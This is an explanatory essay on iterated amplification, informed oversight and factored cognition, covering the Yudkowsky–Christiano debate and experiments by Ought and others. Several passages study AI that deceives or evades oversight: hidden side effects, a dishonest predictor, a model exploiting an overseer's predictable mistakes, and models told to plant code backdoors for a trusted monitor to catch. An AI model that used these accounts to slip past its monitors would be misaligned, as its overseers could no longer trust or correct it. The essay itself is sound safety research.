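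In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a reader suggested that the system's contact with reality comes from the questions a person answers without consulting a model. Someone agreed that this is true of the training data, but replied that the amplified system gets no signal like a game's result while it works on a question.

Amplification might also repair some of the damage that distillation does. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) applies the terms "aligned" and "capable" to Go. A weak program that tries to win is aligned but not capable. A strong program with an arbitrary value function has the opposite problem, because its search steers skilfully towards positions it wrongly rates highly. In AlphaGo Zero, search (amplification) improves both alignment and capability by more than copying the search (distillation)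 reduces them.

AlexMennen therefore argues that distillation needn't preserve alignment perfectly, as long as the next round of amplification corrects the errors it introduces. This requires less of each distillation step than the induction argument does. But AlphaGo Zero finds its mistakes by examining the positions that follow, whereas amplification relies on the overseer to notice them, so a fault that the overseer can't detect would survive every round.

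### The Rubik's Cube program

As an example of an undetectable fault, Yudkowsky describes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also drives the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. A developer can run the program to see whether it works and count its moves to see how efficient it is, but neither check would reveal the signals.

Here X is solving the cube, and Y is the signal. The developer can easily train for X, but wants a program optimised for X and nothing else. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. A careful team has to rule out every possible Y, a step that a careless team can skip once it has trained on the test for X. He thought it very plausible that difficulties of this kind would add two years to a safe project.

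In Christiano's slightly different account of the cause, reinforcement learning selects an agent only for X, but the agent may itself be pursuing Y. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, treats the same gap as an open problem. It lists a hidden optimiser as one reason a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem. If a person wouldn't hide a signal in the program, neither would a perfect copy of that person, so nobody would need to know what to look for. Yudkowsky considered this the main appeal of Christiano's work. It offered a way around the usual dangers of reinforcement learning, and he knew people, including Christiano, whom he would trust with a great deal of power.

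Christiano agreed that a perfect copy would solve the problem, but he thought perfect copying was implausible and had never meant to rely on it. The question is then how much protection an imperfect copy provides. Yudkowsky thought that this depended on the kind of imperfection:

- A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano, but with an IQ five points lower, would be about as trustworthy as the original.
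- A copy whose output was merely close to the original's by some numerical measure could lose the guarantee very quickly, because a clever system can do a lot of harm with small changes.
- A copy that people couldn't tell from a human would provide no protection against any side effect that people can't detect.

One commenter thought this too pessimistic, arguing that if the copy is very accurate and the person would never disguise a harmful plan, then disguising one would be a gross error in the copy. That is persuasive if the training measures closeness to what the person intends. But ordinary imitation loss measures closeness to the person's actual output, and Christiano's example of the block-stacking robot shows that a learner can reduce this loss by always failing.

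Another commenter proposed changing X. If X means being a competent, correctable assistant that avoids catastrophes, a model that really had X would avoid hidden signals because people wouldn't approve of them. The commenter recognised that most of the difficulty then lies in training a model to have X rather than an approximation of it.

### How exact a copy has to be

Yudkowsky argued that making the copies exact would be harder than building a system that surpasses the person. For example, it is easier to write a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shuusaku than one whose play a scholar couldn't distinguish from his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. To copy another mind exactly, a system needs all of that mind's abilities in addition to its own.

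The critique centres on a dilemma. An imitator good enough to preserve someone's decency, even inside a strange bureaucracy, would be a very powerful AI, and developers would need a way to trust it before they could use it to make AI trustworthy. If they settled for a weaker imitator, they would lose the guarantee that made imitation attractive. Yudkowsky therefore thought the scheme would never get started, would fail, or would kill everyone, depending on how powerful the imitator was.

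The argument about exact copying is good, since a perfect copy of a person must be able to do whatever that person can. The other steps are less certain. The first half of the dilemma assumes that a very capable imitator would have dangerous aims, which Cohen and Hutter dispute. A commenter on the critique likewise noted that programs already predicted stock prices better than people without trying to escape their computers.

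Yudkowsky expected such aims by analogy with evolution, in an interview that a commenter quoted. Natural selection optimised human ancestors for passing on their genes until it produced general intelligence, but humans ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit goal of spreading their genes. He expected gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, to go wrong in the same way.

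Christiano answered that evolution had done nothing to prevent this. Developers could train a model on cases where the intended goal and other goals lead to different actions, and on cases where nobody seems to be watching. They could also use an overseer nearly as intelligent as the model. He compared training an assistant to accept correction with breeding an animal for docility, which he thought much easier than breeding a species to pursue one precise goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods would be enough to breed docile superhumans.

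The second half of the dilemma assumes that a weaker copy loses its protection, and Christiano disputed this too. He wanted imperfect copies that would "mess up all over the place" but never search for ways to do harm. Their incompetence alone wouldn't make them dangerous, but it might make them useless, and amplification would have to solve that problem.

Yudkowsky listed the conditions that would change his mind. Developers would have to be able to build copies of a person, with a given degree of imperfection, before someone else's AI caused a catastrophe. Those copies, and equally imperfect copies of teams of them, would have to keep the original person's goodness. The teams would have to be capable enough to remove the danger from other AI projects, while their members' good intentions still governed what the teams did. Finally, developers would need a way, within their resources, to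 trust the system that does the copying.

### The cost of catching a dishonest predictor

Christiano had once suggested a way to establish that trust, and Yudkowsky estimated what it would require. Developers would train a million predictors, in the hope that at least one had accurate prediction as its only goal. When the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask a real person and discard the predictors that were wrong.

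A dishonest predictor could be very subtle. Yudkowsky imagined a bureaucracy that sends a quadrillion messages, a billion of which offer an opening for an attack. He supposed that the predictor moves just 0.0001% of its probability from messages that people really send to harmful ones. Each comparison with a real person then multiplies its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by 0.999999. After a million comparisons the odds have fallen only to

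0.999999¹’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of their starting value. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million comparisons. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million, because some members of a large group of dishonest predictors could gain an advantage through lucky bets. Each comparison requires a person to think for a day, so the total is about 38,000 years of work. Running a million predictors would also make the system a million times slower.

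Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce the number of comparisons to a small constant for each bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about training large groups of predictors, and agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable. Yudkowsky thought a system 20 times slower than its rivals might still be useful, whereas Christiano had little hope for one even 10 times slower.

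### Looking inside the model

By 2018 Christiano was relying on two other remedies. The first, informed oversight, gives the overseer enough insight into the model's reasoning to find hidden side effects. The second is a set of techniques to stop a model from behaving dangerously in rare or unfamiliar situations. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

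Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the first problem using a strong agent, B, that oversees a weaker agent, A. A produces an action y, and B gives A a reward, B(y). U(y) is how good the action really is by B's standards. A's best way to earn a high reward is to do good work, unless it can predict where B(y) will differ from U(y), in which case it can exploit B's mistakes.

B can make predictable mistakes even if it is more intelligent than A, because A knows how it produced y. A computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but a far more powerful one may be unable to recover them from the product. Similarly, the author of the Rubik's Cube program knows about the phone signals, while the reviewer has to discover them. More copies of X make H a more capable reviewer but don't by themselves give H this knowledge.

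One remedy is to show B the reasoning behind y, but according to LessWrong's entry on the problem, *informed oversight*, B must then know something about how A's mind is organised. Christiano suggested that the model and a second system that explains its reasoning could share weights, so that the information in one is available to the other. Developers would still have to check whether the explanations were true.

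Developers could also reward A for informative explanations. But Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation would sometimes lower B's opinion of the action, so A would lose reward by being open about what it has done.

Another way to encourage honesty is to combine occasional inspections with heavy penalties. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares this to a tax audit. Suppose the amplified overseer inspects one action in a hundred and always finds a violation if there is one. A model that gains one point from each undetected violation would lose on average if the penalty were more than 99 points. This saves work, because most actions need no inspection. But if the overseer can't recognise the phone signals when it inspects them, no penalty will be large enough to deter the model.

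Christiano hoped to handle rare and unfamiliar situations with adversarial training, formal verification, and tools that show how a model reasons. Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and then trains it on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an attempt to do this with a model that continued stories. A classifier had to reject continuations in which someone got hurt, and people used a purpose-built tool to find examples that it missed. Readers can recognise this kind of failure, so the experiment doesn't address side effects that people can't detect.

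Including safety in the ordinary training score isn't enough either. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that this ensures good behaviour only on average, and only if the model is used in situations like those in its training. A model that waited for one unusual opportunity to misbehave could still score very well on average.

Christiano accepted that all the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were real, but he couldn't see why they would be as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He also thought other approaches, including MIRI's work on the mathematical theory of rational agents, would face most of them. Yudkowsky maintained that the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

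Developers can test informed oversight on a small scale by planting side effects in a model's work and counting how many the overseer finds. The Backdoor Code game that Engels and colleagues used was close to such a test. But their low estimate was for a reviewer weaker than the model under review, and an amplified overseer is meant to be more capable than that model. If an amplified overseer still missed most of the planted side effects, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's plan. Finding most of them would be weaker evidence for the plan, because testers can plant only the kinds of side effect that somebody has already thought of.

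## Can hard tasks be divided into pieces a person can judge?

Yudkowsky's one-day mathematicians and Christiano's 100,000 scientists with a week each are guesses about what people can do. Researchers can test such guesses on people without training any model, and a few have tried. Others have since run similar tests in which language models do some or all of the work.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

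Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), the text of a talk, defines factored cognition as the research question of whether and how people can break complex thinking into small pieces that each make sense. The hypothesis is that, for the tasks that matter, many short pieces of work can add up to what an expert produces by working for much longer, even if the people doing them know almost nothing about the rest of the task.

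Ought proposed a concrete set-up for this. Each person gets one question, a workspace and perhaps 15 minutes. They can write notes, ask subquestions or reply. A different person answers each subquestion in a separate workspace, and a budget limits how much work each question can set off. If a question concerns something too long to paste in, such as a novel, it contains a pointer that the next person can open. Nobody remembers anything from another workspace, so people share information only in writing, which a model could learn from.

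The first question in the talk is whether such a group can match one person working over a long time on "essentially all important tasks". If so, the next is whether adding more workspaces would let the group achieve as much as any other systematic method could. Supervising a general AI system requires a positive answer for nearly every kind of task, because developers can't choose what the system will be asked. If only some useful tasks can be divided, the approach would still help with those.

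In one sense, any task a computer can do can be divided, because people in workspaces can carry out the steps of any program, as the Turing machine results for HCH also show. If a group fails, it is therefore because it couldn't come up with the right program in 15-minute pieces, not because it couldn't run it. This is the difficulty behind Yudkowsky's example of Hessian-free optimisation.

Ought gave its own example of a hard task, an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier exercises and picked up habits that are difficult to put into words. A group of newcomers would have to replace those habits with something explicit, perhaps a written account of what each term means and what follows from it. Ought's speaker admitted he didn't really know how to do this. He compared the project to early AI research, which tried to write down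 the rules of thought by hand and failed. He thought Ought's main advantage was that it could accept methods that need far too many resources to run in practice.

### Dividing at a tolerable cost

A task may be divisible in principle but take more work than anyone could do. Suppose judges must decide whether two sentences contradict each other, in a language none of them can read. One method suggested in the talk is to work out the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases. This would take an enormous number of steps, and designing the division would be much harder than it would be for someone who knew the language to answer the question.

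Amplification can avoid this work only if X learns to replace whole branches of the tree, which it almost certainly couldn't do for perfect chess. Automating most of the individual steps wouldn't be enough, because if a question takes ten million steps and a model handles 90% of them, people still have a million to do.

A reader of the talk asked why anyone would divide a question that a person could answer whole, since X learns only from the final answer. There is little reason to, except that short pieces of work make training examples cheaper to collect. For oversight, the pieces need only be small enough for H to handle with help, so a 15-minute limit with no shared memory is a harsher test than amplification requires.

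### The case from ordinary organisations

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks everyday experience has already settled the matter. He described his critique as deliberately one-sided and based on his intuitions, and said his considered views were usually kinder. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He answers the argument that copies have no careers to protect by saying that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and bureaucracies still work badly. He blames a shortage of coordination and of good interfaces, meaning clear agreements about what one part of an organisation hands to another.

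Someone who divides a problem has to know how the parts will affect each other, and with an unfamiliar problem they usually don't. An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described designing hardware in teams of about ten, whose members had to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlapped. The best answer to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip could disappear once someone realised what the customer really needed. A specialist alone in a workspace with a question about the laser would have no reason to look at the algorithm. The engineer expected such a project to fail if 100 people each worked on it for a tenth of the time.

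Wentworth also considers pairs of people who have all the necessary knowledge between them. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write one. Wentworth expects an owner with legal training to get a much better contract than the pair would. He has seen the same thing with product designers who can program. For centuries, businesses have had good reasons to close this gap, but they still have no general way to do it. Cotra proposed similarly structured experiments, called sandwiching, in which a non-expert and a capable model together try to match an expert, and Wentworth thinks the experiments' results are predictable.

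The objection applies even if most of a job divides easily. A transit plan might depend on twenty subquestions, nineteen of them straightforward. If the twentieth is how a new line will change where people live, and nobody can answer it in pieces, the other nineteen answers may not be enough to choose a design. Wentworth adds that a plan to align AI by dividing problems into pieces works only if the large majority of real problems can be divided, so it would fail if exceptions kept turning up.

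His examples are good evidence that division loses something, but weaker evidence about a single round of amplification, which only has to improve on X. The owner and the lawyer write a worse contract than an ideal expert would, but presumably a better one than the owner would write alone. The gap to the expert becomes important later, when developers want the system to compete with models trained in other ways.

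### What copies would change

One commenter thought Wentworth had underrated the effect of conflicting interests. Nearly all economic theories of why organisations are inefficient assume that the people in them want different things, and without that assumption most of the inefficiency disappears from the models. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

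Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely to report their exposure to the virus, yet they spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Most of the negotiating stopped once they agreed that anyone could do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Although they were honest and had similar aims, they had needed a quick way to find out how bad an outing was for the others. Copies of one person, each reading different material, would have the same problem.

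A better reply is that when a company invents a careful procedure for dividing tasks, it has to teach it to every employee, whereas developers would teach it to one model and every copy would know it. Wentworth accepted this point, and added that if the scheme depends on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test such procedures on people soon.

Respondents also argued that a large enough group could use strategies that no human institution has been able to try. After 100 rounds in which each agent asks two subquestions, X approximates a group of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or roughly 10³⁰. Wentworth objected that bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and that people could defend any failing idea by supposing that everything changes at some immense size. One respondent partly agreed, accepting that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at least slightly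 better than the smaller one before it, but he expected this to hold. Wentworth thought that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone, but mainly because the team would stay small.

The two therefore disagree much less about the first round than about the hundredth. Trials with a few dozen people mostly test the early rounds, and the scheme could work even if no such group ever solved a hard textbook exercise. A supporter who made this point said that Ought had picked tasks where success would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, rather than tasks where failure would refute it. That is a fair reason not to read too much into a failed trial. But the claim about very large trees still has no direct evidence from human trials, because nobody can run a tree that large with people.

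### Programming and other formal tasks

Ought's relay experiment used problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. Each participant worked on a problem for about ten minutes, left notes in a shared document and passed it to the next person. One suggested problem was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. The researcher who suggested it was 75% confident of solving it in five hours, but expected to make little progress in ten minutes.

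A problem that takes one person five hours would take a relay 30 ten-minute turns if no time were lost in handing over. Before anyone had played, another researcher predicted that the relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person, which is over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. He was more hopeful about problems that take 45 minutes, though he thought the fifth player might ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer.

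Something like that happened, according to a participant whose account Wentworth passed on. Players spent their time catching up and repeated each other's work, until somebody, usually the same person, put the notes aside and solved the whole problem in one turn. Another player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. Turns went better when someone had left a definite task. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

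In a later comment on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, an organiser said the groups had found the problems hard, but that the cause might have been the choice of problems, the teams or the software. He didn't think the relay showed much about the scientific question. His practical lesson was to decide what a piece of work should produce before assigning it. Players also worked in sequence on one long document instead of each receiving a self-contained question, so the relay tested short turns more than it tested dividing a problem into parts.

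Formal tasks look much more promising when someone already knows how to divide them. In the 2018 experiments, a program supplied the correct division and X learned all five tasks. Sandoval and Rushing (2025) applied factored cognition to programming with newer models, in a setting where the stronger model might be hostile. A weaker model that the developers trusted split a programming problem into parts, and the stronger model solved each part separately. The researchers had instructed the stronger model to insert backdoors, and the trusted model checked the solutions for them. It was much better at spotting backdoors in short partial solutions than in complete ones.

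This is encouraging, given how badly weaker reviewers did in Engels and colleagues' Backdoor Code game. But programming suits the method unusually well, because a programmer can specify what a function takes in and must return. That specification gives the people or models working on the function the kind of interface that Wentworth considers scarce. Neither result shows that people can find the right division for a formal problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

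### Judging an argument one step at a time

In its next experiment, which involved no machine learning, Ought gave people the pieces of a task instead of asking them to divide it themselves. Ought's general question, according to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, was when a group can accomplish complex thinking if each member has minimal context.

Ought (2020) used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then argued for it using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

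The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others assumed that the subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed. In debate, the judge usually sees the whole exchange rather than one step.

The researchers compared judges who saw only a claim, judges who also saw quotations, and judges who each saw one step of an argument with subclaims. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with at least four judgements of each step.

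| What the judges evaluated | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| An argument with subclaims, one step at a time | 69% | 91% | 42% |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. With subclaims, the method accepted 10 true claims and 1 false one, and rejected 14 true claims. For oversight, rejecting a true claim is less serious than accepting a false one, but a method that rejects more than half of the true claims would be hard to use.

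These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers saw the results before choosing how to combine several judges' estimates of a step and how high the combined estimate had to be. When they took the median estimate and required at least 75%, accuracy on the arguments with subclaims fell to 55%, and four in ten accepted claims were false. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they thought even the false claims were more likely true than not.

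Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted under one of these settings. In eight, the judges had failed to notice that essential evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims, that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, seemed to support this, but the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The critic could respond only with quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

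Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but the evidence was scattered through about 5,000 characters, and the critic could quote only about 200.

Mistakes also accumulate when every step must pass. If judges correctly accept each valid step 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, a true claim with four steps passes only 66% of the time. Larger trees make each step simpler but give the judges more chances to go wrong. Ought expected larger trees, written rebuttals and better instructions to improve the results, but hadn't yet tested any of them. It concluded that the method could separate some good arguments from bad ones but was brittle even for arguments of a few steps. The experiment also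 couldn't show whether subclaims had helped, since the difference between 65% and 69% may be due to chance.

### Summarising books and answering questions about papers

Language models let researchers try division on much longer texts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to summarise whole novels, which were far too long for the model to take in at once. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People could write or judge the summary of a passage without reading the whole book, which made the training practical.

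The study also compared imitation with reward training. The researchers first trained the model to copy summaries written by people, then trained it further with a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of its summaries. Reward training gave better summaries than imitation alone. Written summaries and comparisons were about equally useful as training data at first, but after 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, further comparisons improved the model much more than further written summaries did. People could also make a comparison about three times as fast as they could write a summary.

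The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020 and asked people who had read the books to rate the summaries. The best model matched the quality of a human summary for about 5% of books, and its average was well below the human one. Its summaries often read like a list of events, probably partly because the task was divided. Someone summarising chapter two alone can't know that a minor character will turn out to be the murderer, so they may leave the character out before anyone compares the chapters.

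Dividing the text in a fixed way was enough to produce a passable summary. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues (2023) at Ought worked on improving the division. They wanted language models to answer questions about scientific papers, so they wrote a program that split each question into smaller calls to a model. They compared the program's answers with known ones and looked for the step that had failed. They then divided that step further or gave the model more context, and ran the program again.

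| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a clinical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judging whether participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains on realistic work, but the people who achieved them could see where the program had gone wrong by comparing its answers with the right ones. On the questions amplification is meant for, H has to notice a bad division without having the right answers.

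Dividing a question may also make a model's reasoning easier to check. A language model can write out plausible steps that have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* compared ordinary written reasoning with methods that have the model answer subquestions, including one where it answers each subquestion separately. The subquestion methods performed well, and their steps explained the model's answers more faithfully. A person reading those steps can learn more about how the model reached its answer, though the steps can still be wrong.

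In reading tasks, people and models can do useful work on pieces of a text without seeing the whole. They do worst when the meaning depends on tone, on something missing, or on connections between distant passages.

### Using division to guide current models

Recent studies have the model do some of the dividing and ask people only for judgements. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried this on a task like that of Wentworth's designer and programmer. A person without technical training wants a website but can describe it only vaguely. A model breaks the request into a tree of smaller decisions, such as what the site should do and how it should look. For each decision, the person picks or ranks options, or says they don't care or don't know. The model uses each answer to revise the rest of the tree, and finally writes a specification for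 programmers.

The researchers tested 37 cases with simulated users. For each case, a language model had written a detailed specification based on a real website, which served as the user's hidden requirements. Another model played the user, and a third counted how many of those requirements the final document met.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
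|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares the tree with free conversation for Gemini, and free conversation did worse than asking no questions. Compared with the coding tool, the tree's relative gain was 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude. The only real person in the study, a non-expert whom Zhou and colleagues hired for ten cases, also got better documents as the questions went on.

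This is modest evidence against Wentworth's prediction about sandwiching, since dividing the task helped a non-expert get more of what they wanted. But about a third or more of the requirements were still missing. The study also tested division only on the easier half of the problem. Every question was about the user's own preferences, which no expert knows better than the user, and nobody asked the user whether the resulting software was secure.

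*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested judgements of that more difficult kind, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were factual, and others were about whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. In one version, Gemini divided each question into subtasks. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest for them. It then combined the answers or divided the unresolved parts again.

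Three people answered each question, and the researchers took the most common answer. Accuracy was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with the subtasks. On questions that Gemini got right when working alone, people's accuracy rose by 11.5 points. But on questions that it got wrong, where an overseer is most useful, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The subtasks often left people little to do. On one set of factual questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it had left none blank, so people were reviewing a finished answer split into pieces. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparison of conditions doesn't establish that the help caused the differences. Amplification gives H more control, because H chooses the subquestions. But H still reads X's answers to them, and if people tend to accept such answers, dividing a question won't by itself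 help H notice when X is wrong.

### Open-ended research

Groups can sometimes do original research through small contributions. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether strangers could solve hard mathematical problems together online. Scientific American reported that he noted that in most online collaborations each scientist does a small part of a larger project, but he was interested in problems that don't split up so naturally. Within six weeks, the resulting group, Polymath, had a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a difficult result.

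The Polymath Project is evidence that several people can do deep work together. It is much weaker evidence for factored cognition, because its members were mathematicians who could read the entire discussion and think about it for weeks, so they divided the work without giving up the context.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute describe a further difficulty in AI safety research. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all assume that a single person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly, but many subquestions in safety research are matters of judgement. Suppose the main question is whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own aims. One subquestion might be how much we can learn about that model from an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned one. Experts can disagree about this even when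 they all understand the experiment, and a mistake could invalidate the overall conclusion.

Division would still help if each of these subquestions were easier to judge correctly than the original question. The institute's researchers treat how often this happens as unknown. They also point out that the answers are probabilities, which are hard to combine when they depend on each other. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and each of ten papers would, on its own, double those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption and add nothing else, the odds are only 2 to 1. Someone who sees one paper at a time can't tell which case applies, so whoever combines the answers still has to look at all the papers together to understand how they are related.

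No trial so far has shown a group, human or artificial, producing expert research by combining short pieces of work done with little context. The institute's researchers suggest testing this with research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that experts know the results but the model doesn't. Developers could give these projects to non-experts, with the model's help, and compare different ways of dividing the work to see whether any of them brings the non-experts closer to the right conclusions.

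## Do errors and hidden aims grow with the tree and with retraining?

Even when people divide a task well, some of the answers they get back will be wrong, and no game result will correct them.

### One wrong answer in the stone game

In the stone game, a pile of three is a loss for the player to move. Suppose X learns that it is a win, and training then continues with larger piles as before.

| Pile | What X tells H | H's answer | Correct answer |
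|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 is a win, 2 is a win | loss | win |
| 5 | 4 is a loss, 3 is a win | win | win |
| 6 | 5 is a win, 4 is a loss | win | loss |
| 7 | 6 is a win, 5 is a win | loss | win |
| 8 | 7 is a loss, 6 is a win | win | win |
| 9 | 8 is a win, 7 is a loss | win | loss |
| 10 | 9 is a win, 8 is a win | loss | win |

The answers for piles 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 are now wrong. Above 3, only every third pile (5, 8, 11 and so on) gets a right answer, and only by luck, because both of the answers H heard were false. A player with five stones who relied on X would take one, leaving four. The opponent could then take one more and go on to win.

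H followed the rule correctly every time. Someone who compared each answer with the two below it would find a contradiction only at pile 3.

Further training can repair the damage if it keeps returning to pile 3. H receives the correct answers that piles 1 and 2 are wins and again answers "loss" for pile 3, which gives X another chance to learn it. If every round covers all the piles and X learns each new answer perfectly, X corrects pile 3 in the first round, then piles 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, one per round. The repair works because H judges the empty pile without X's help, and all the other answers depend on that judgement. It fails if X can't learn the right answer for pile 3, or if H makes the same mistake.

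### Voting among copies

The tree described earlier, with ten subquestions per question and five levels of subquestions, contains 111,111 answers. If each copy makes a mistake of its own 1% of the time, about 1,111 of those answers contain one. Putting each question to three copies and taking the majority answer helps a great deal if the copies err independently. The majority is then wrong only when at least two of the three are:

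3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03%, or 33 wrong answers in the whole tree. Five copies would leave about one, and seven would probably leave none.

Voting also stops errors from building up between levels. Suppose each question has two halves, H needs both to get the answer right, and each copy has a 1% chance of making its own mistake. Without voting, the error rate is 1% at the bottom of the tree and 3%, 7%, 14% and 27% at the next four levels up. If three independent copies vote on each half, the error rate stays at about 1.1% however deep the tree is.

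Copies of one model aren't independent, however. A language model picks its words partly at random, so copies may answer the same question differently, and voting removes mistakes that come from this randomness. But the copies share all their weights. If X has learned a false figure for the cost of tunnelling, every copy will tend to give that figure, and voting won't correct it. If one error in ten were of this kind, about 111 wrong answers would remain in the tree no matter how many copies voted.

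H can reduce the overlap by asking the same question in different ways. One group of copies might estimate the cost of a tunnel from similar projects while another adds up labour and materials. Developers could also train several models on different data. Both methods take more work than a vote, and neither removes a mistake that all the sources share.

### Mistakes over many steps

So far each answer has been a single step. When a model takes many steps, an early mistake also changes the situations it faces later. If a program learns to drive by copying a careful driver, most of its training examples come from the middle of the lane. It has few examples of how to get back if it drifts towards the edge, so it is likely to make another mistake there.

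Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose an imitator departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets. If the task has T steps and each step costs at most 1, then

J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. Take ε = 0.1% and 100 steps. An imitator that recovered at once from every mistake would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. If it stayed lost after its first mistake, it would make about five. The bound allows ten.

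Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this bound is tight, in the sense that some tasks really do produce quadratic growth. They propose a repair called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The demonstrator does the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner does the task. For each situation it reaches, the demonstrator says what they would have done there.
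3. The program adds these answers to all the earlier examples, and the learner trains again on the whole collection. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

The learner now gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The bound changes from T²ε to uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a good driver can steer back within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if one mistake sends the car over a cliff, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

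Iterated amplification already includes something like this repair, because H keeps supplying transcripts as X changes. But DAgger assumes a demonstrator who knows what to do wherever the learner ends up. H's answers depend on X's, so H's demonstrations get worse when X's answers do.

Plain copying may also be less fragile than the 2010 result suggests. Ross and Bagnell hold ε fixed as the task gets longer, but a longer demonstration also contains more examples. If one rule governs every step, n demonstrations of T steps supply nT examples of that rule. The error rate ε can then fall roughly in proportion to 1/(nT), so T²ε grows only in proportion to T/n.

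Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out when this happens. The learner must train on the loss −log p(a*|s), which X uses. The model must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, and the set of policies it can represent can't be too large. If the total penalty for a run also has a fixed limit, as when only final success or failure counts, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the length of the task.

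The condition that amplification makes hardest to meet is that the model can represent what it copies. For example, X almost certainly couldn't represent perfect chess play.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

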